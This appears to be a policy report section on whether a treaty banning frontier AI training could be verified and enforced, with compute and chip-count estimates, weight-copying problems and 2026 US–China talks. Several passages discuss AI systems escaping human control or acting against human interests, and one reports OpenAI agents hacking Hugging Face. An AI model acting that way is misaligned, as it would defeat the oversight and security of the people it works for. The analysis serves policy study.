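The techniques of managed access have rough counterparts in AI. Inspectors checking a compute cap can mostly work from chip counts, meters and schedules, while the developer covers up its software as a factory covers unrelated equipment. In place of random selective access, inspectors could ask the developer to repeat a few segments of a training run, chosen at random, perhaps on a computer that both sides trust. Developers could also file a hash of their code as they write it, which is a short fingerprint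 that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors could later ask for a particular file and check that it was the original.

Scher suggests having an AI reviewer read all the code and report only whether it found a violation. In principle this could protect secrets better than a human inspector does, because the company could erase the reviewer afterwards. But the company must trust that the program leaks nothing, and the inspectors must trust that nobody has tricked it, swapped it or shown it the wrong files. Chip makers have built part of the solution, a sealed area inside the chip that can confirm what code it is running. According to Ansari, the H100's version does not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include every large training run.

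Staffing is a less technical weakness. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire, and some of them would leave to join one of those companies after seeing its competitors' work.

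## Could a ban on frontier AI hold while the means to build it remain?

A ban can hold while the civilian industry that could be used to break it remains, if other governments can stop a violator before it finishes or if cheating would not be worthwhile. Governments often could not stop a chemical weapons violator in time, so the chemical ban depends on cheating not being worthwhile. For frontier AI, the time a violator needs is easier to estimate, but the reward for cheating could be much larger.

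### How long a secret run would take

The length of a training run follows from four numbers. C is now the training compute, n the number of hidden chips, p the number of operations each chip performs per second, and u the share of time the chips are in use (C and p meant other things in the cost condition):

T = C / (n × p × u)

Developers rarely publish C, so it has to be estimated. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. Ansari reports that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which would bring that figure to roughly 1.6 × 10^26 by 2026. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The calculation below uses the Grok 4 figure, though newer models may have needed more.

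For the chip, a sensible choice is Nvidia's H200. It is the most advanced one that China can buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It performs about 10^15 operations a second, like the older H100, and the calculation assumes that it is in use half the time. With 100,000 of these chips:

T = 5 × 10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days

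| Chips | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run at the draft treaty's 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 23 days | 1 hour |
| 100,000 | 116 days | 6 hours |
| 25,000 | 15.2 months | 22 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 23 days |

For a country like Iraq, detection and response would take about 15.2 months if other governments needed a year to be convinced and then followed the chemical convention's procedures. If they took as long under an AI ban, 25,000 chips would finish a training run the size of Grok 4's just as other governments were ready to act, and more chips would finish it sooner. If detection and response took seven years, as they did in Syria, about 4,500 chips would be enough.

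These times leave out buying the chips and building a place to run them, which could add a year or more. Satellite images and customs checks are most likely to reveal the project at that stage. The times also leave out failed attempts. On the other hand, Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2.5 times as many operations a second as the H200, so 10,000 of them would do the work of about 25,000 H200s.

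The calculation also shows how loose earlier reporting rules were. Ansari notes that the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast internal connections. That is about 100,000 H100s, four times as many as could finish before a 15-month response. He also finds that none of the American, European or British arrangements includes an independent technical check on the compute that developers report.

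### The shrinking cluster

If the compute needed for a given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, as Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, the number of chips needed to reach that ability within 15.2 months falls at the same rate. The table is based on a power draw of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Its last column shows what would happen if a ban on research slowed progress to a tenth of its present rate.

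| Years after signing | Compute to match Grok 4 (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power | Chips needed if progress slows to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 25,000 | 35 MW | 25,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 8,300 | 12 MW | 22,400 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 2,800 | 4 MW | 20,100 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 930 | 1.3 MW | 18,000 |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 100 | 0.14 MW | 14,400 |

A 35-megawatt site uses as much electricity as a town and would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence agency, but a 0.14-megawatt site would look like an office building. So the speed condition might hold for the first year or two of a ban and then fail, unless the research ban worked. By contrast, the recipe for mustard agent and the tonnage an army needs have barely changed in a century.

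A cap on training would probably slow progress even without a research ban, because developers test new methods partly by running large experiments, which the cap would stop. Nobody knows how much progress would slow.

### Could anyone act in time?

Wasil and colleagues want violations detected before the violator gains a "meaningful unauthorized advantage". Besides satellites and informers, they suggest checking customs records for a surge in chip imports that a country's declared data centres cannot explain, and bank records for large hardware purchases. They also list ways to evade detection, such as buying through shell companies, using older chips and making chips at home.

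Domestic chip production matters most for China. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, China would need more chips and electricity for the same training run, but it would be harder to estimate its chip count from foreign sales records.

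A government could also break the ban openly, for example by expelling the inspectors from a declared data centre and starting a forbidden run on chips already installed there. Other countries would know at once, but 500,000 chips would finish the run in 23 days. The chemical convention's procedures would still be in their first month, and the 90 days that the Executive Council gave Syria to respond would be far too long. Faster options include cutting the site's power by sabotage, a cyberattack or an air strike. Against China or the United States, any of these could start a war.

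Automatic limits inside the chips would avoid that choice. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof caps that would stop a run at a set number of operations, reducing the response time almost to zero. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of tiny security circuits on each chip count down a usage allowance, and 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. No working prototype exists, and a state could avoid the caps by making its own chips without them. Until capped chips are widespread, other governments could rarely stop an open breakout by a major power in time, so the ban would depend on that power not wanting to try.

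### What a single success might be worth

Violations of the chemical weapons ban kill people, but each one does limited damage. The ban has remained in force even though Syria gassed its own towns and the evidence points to Russia having poisoned several people. Supporters of an AI ban argue that similar violations would defeat its purpose, because a single secret training run might be enough to cause lasting harm.

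In one version of this argument, the first state to train a far more capable system gains a lasting military and economic lead. In the other, the system escapes its makers' control. Wasil and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals could act against human interests on its own, and note that many experts think adequate safeguards may take years or decades of research. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the extreme case as a permanent loss of human control.

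If either version is right, even a low rate of violations becomes a substantial risk over time. Suppose the chance that somebody completes a dangerous run in secret is 2 percent each year. The chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 percent, over ten years and 33 percent over twenty. At 5 percent a year, those figures rise to 40 and 64 percent. An inspectorate that stopped nineteen out of twenty attempts would have an excellent record by the standards of arms control, but it might still fail to prevent a dangerous run.

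Sanctions like those on Russia and Syria would not deter a leader who expects frontier AI to bring a lasting lead, because the gain would be enormous. A leader who expects to lose control of the system has no reason to build it, so a ban among governments that share this fear would partly enforce itself. It could still fail if one government thinks the risk is exaggerated. If ten governments could train such a system and nine feared losing control of it, the tenth could still build it and put them all at risk.

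This is why agreement about the danger matters more for AI than it did for chemical weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, did not need to be persuaded that sarin was poisonous.

### Three replies

Sceptics can answer that a lead may be brief. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, but that did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Leads in AI have been shorter. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's, about four months after OpenAI showed its first.

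But that record comes from a period of open competition. Under a ban, the rivals would have stopped training, so they would be more than a few months behind the cheat and would first have to discover what it had done. They could then move quickly if they had kept their data centres, since 500,000 chips could repeat the run in under a month. Schell's idea that factories can deter factories may therefore suit AI better than nuclear weapons. It fails if the cheat keeps its success secret, or uses its new system to disable the rivals' computers first. The cheat's head start would also grow if AI systems could speed up their own development.

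Another reply is that large training runs are visible. This is a good argument today, when a rapid run needs tens of megawatts, but it weakens each year that training methods improve.

The most persuasive reply is that a low cap leaves a safety margin. Models trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP are already in use, and they have not given any country permanent dominance or permanently escaped human control. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is 500 times lower. A secret run ten times over the cap would be a violation, but it would probably produce a model no more dangerous than those already in use. Small violations would therefore be tolerable, much as they are under the chemical ban.

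The margin also shrinks over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a 500-fold margin is gone in less than six years. If progress slows to a tenth of that rate, the margin lasts about 57 years. The dangerous level is unknown and may be much higher than 5 × 10^26, which would add time. The supporters' argument is therefore strongest for a long ban that does not slow research.

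How much a government would gain from a secret training run is also disputed. Many researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to a system that could dominate or escape. If they are right, a secret run would bring a commercial advantage and some military uses, which a government could reasonably treat as it treats other weapons research. But a treaty has to work for governments that disagree about this, and those that expect to gain the most are probably the most likely to cheat.

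### Can weights be destroyed like nerve gas?

Inspectors could count shells at a depot, watch the furnace and confirm that the chemical agent no longer existed. AI model weights are files, and a copy works as well as the original. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about one or two terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

Making a tonne of mustard agent uses up raw materials, so chemical inspectors can use records of purchases and output to limit how much could be hidden. Copying an AI model uses up nothing that anyone records. If an inspector watched a company delete a model from every server it declared, the inspector would know only that those copies were gone. When developers have published a model's weights, there is no list of who holds copies.

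Weights need chips to run, which gives inspectors some control. Serving millions of users takes large data centres, which governments could find and close. But a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a compressed model with a trillion parameters privately for a few users. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice as many chips without monitoring. In practice, "destroying the stockpile" would mean ending large-scale use of a model while accepting that copies survive.

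A ban on new training avoids most of this problem because it forbids an activity that takes many chips and a lot of time, while existing models stay legal to use. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, is the closer precedent. It would leave existing warheads in place and make new designs harder to develop.

But a cheat could also start from the best available model and improve it, typically with less than 1% of the compute originally used to train it. For Grok 4, 1% is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H200s could perform in 116 days with about 1.4 megawatts. A run that size would be small enough to hide, though how much ability it could add is uncertain.

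A training ban would also lock in the ranking of countries at signing. Those with the best models would keep them, and the others could not lawfully catch up. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this kind of inequality, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted it, and states without nuclear weapons have complained ever since. China would have the most obvious reason to refuse a freeze while the United States was ahead. A ban that covered existing models would be fairer to China, but inspectors could not verify it.

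### What the companies would lose

The American chemical firms that endorsed a ban had no weapons sales to lose, and they kept their plants, products and customers. A frontier AI ban would require AI companies to stop making new frontier models, their main product and the reason investors pay for their data centres.

The loss depends on the kind of ban. If everyone stopped training, existing models would keep their value for longer, because no rival could release a better one, and AI developers would save the cost of training. Their current income might hold up well. Investors who had paid for years of growth would lose a great deal, as would chip companies. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would be harsher over time, because developers could not lawfully train replacements as good as today's leading models.

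A company with a leading model would lose less from a freeze than one trying to catch up. That could explain some of the AI industry's support for going slower, though it does not make the support insincere. Similarly, some of the chemical industry's support for the convention came from a wish to shape the rules.

Governments would also lose something under a ban on frontier AI. Most of the officers who advised on chemical weapons in the 1990s did not want them, but officials in Washington and Beijing treat AI as a source of economic growth and military strength. Few of them would say their countries can do without it.

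### Companies ask for a slower pace

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

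Outside evaluators would give the AI industry some practice at being inspected, as trial inspections did for chemical companies. But these proposals concern the pace of AI development, and neither company has agreed to stop training frontier models. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

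On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". It is closer to an industry code of conduct than to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required each member to pass criminal laws.

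Some American politicians want much more. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay about the risk of losing control of superintelligence. In reply, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports both the essay and her reply. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Wang asked researchers to depart from the "default path", which is less than asking for a ban.

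Voters may limit the industry for other reasons. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that people from both parties showed their opposition to unrestricted growth in data centres in the November midterm elections, mainly because of environmental damage and noise. Trump answered that towns should make the companies pay, and said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, more of the world's computing power would be in one country, where it would be easier to count but harder for other governments to trust.

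### The talks between Washington and Beijing

A ban on frontier AI would need both the United States and China. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent wanted protocols for runaway AI agents and for attacks by groups outside government. He also blamed OpenAI's managers for the July incident in which the company's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and said AI companies could slow their research at any time.

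President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as a way to exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits". The American account, in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". By November the two governments planned to share testing methods and open a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). None of these steps limits what either country may build.

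Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or which operations count as major. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

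The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". He gave no details or date. At the summit in Shenzhen he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. That position would be hard to reconcile with an inspectorate like the OPCW, but it might allow a narrow agreement between the two countries.

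The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. No result had appeared in press coverage by the start of December.

Meanwhile the United States and China were competing as hard as before. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reported that on 1 December China's Commerce Ministry objected to the limits on chips and rented computing power, and to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups.

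Export limits slow a secret Chinese training run, which helps meet the speed condition, but they also give China a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign register covers. They also make a freeze look like an attempt to keep China behind. The US–Soviet agreements of 1989 and 1990 came when both countries were ready to give up weapons they no longer valued much. The United States and China have so far agreed to warn each other about accidents. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.
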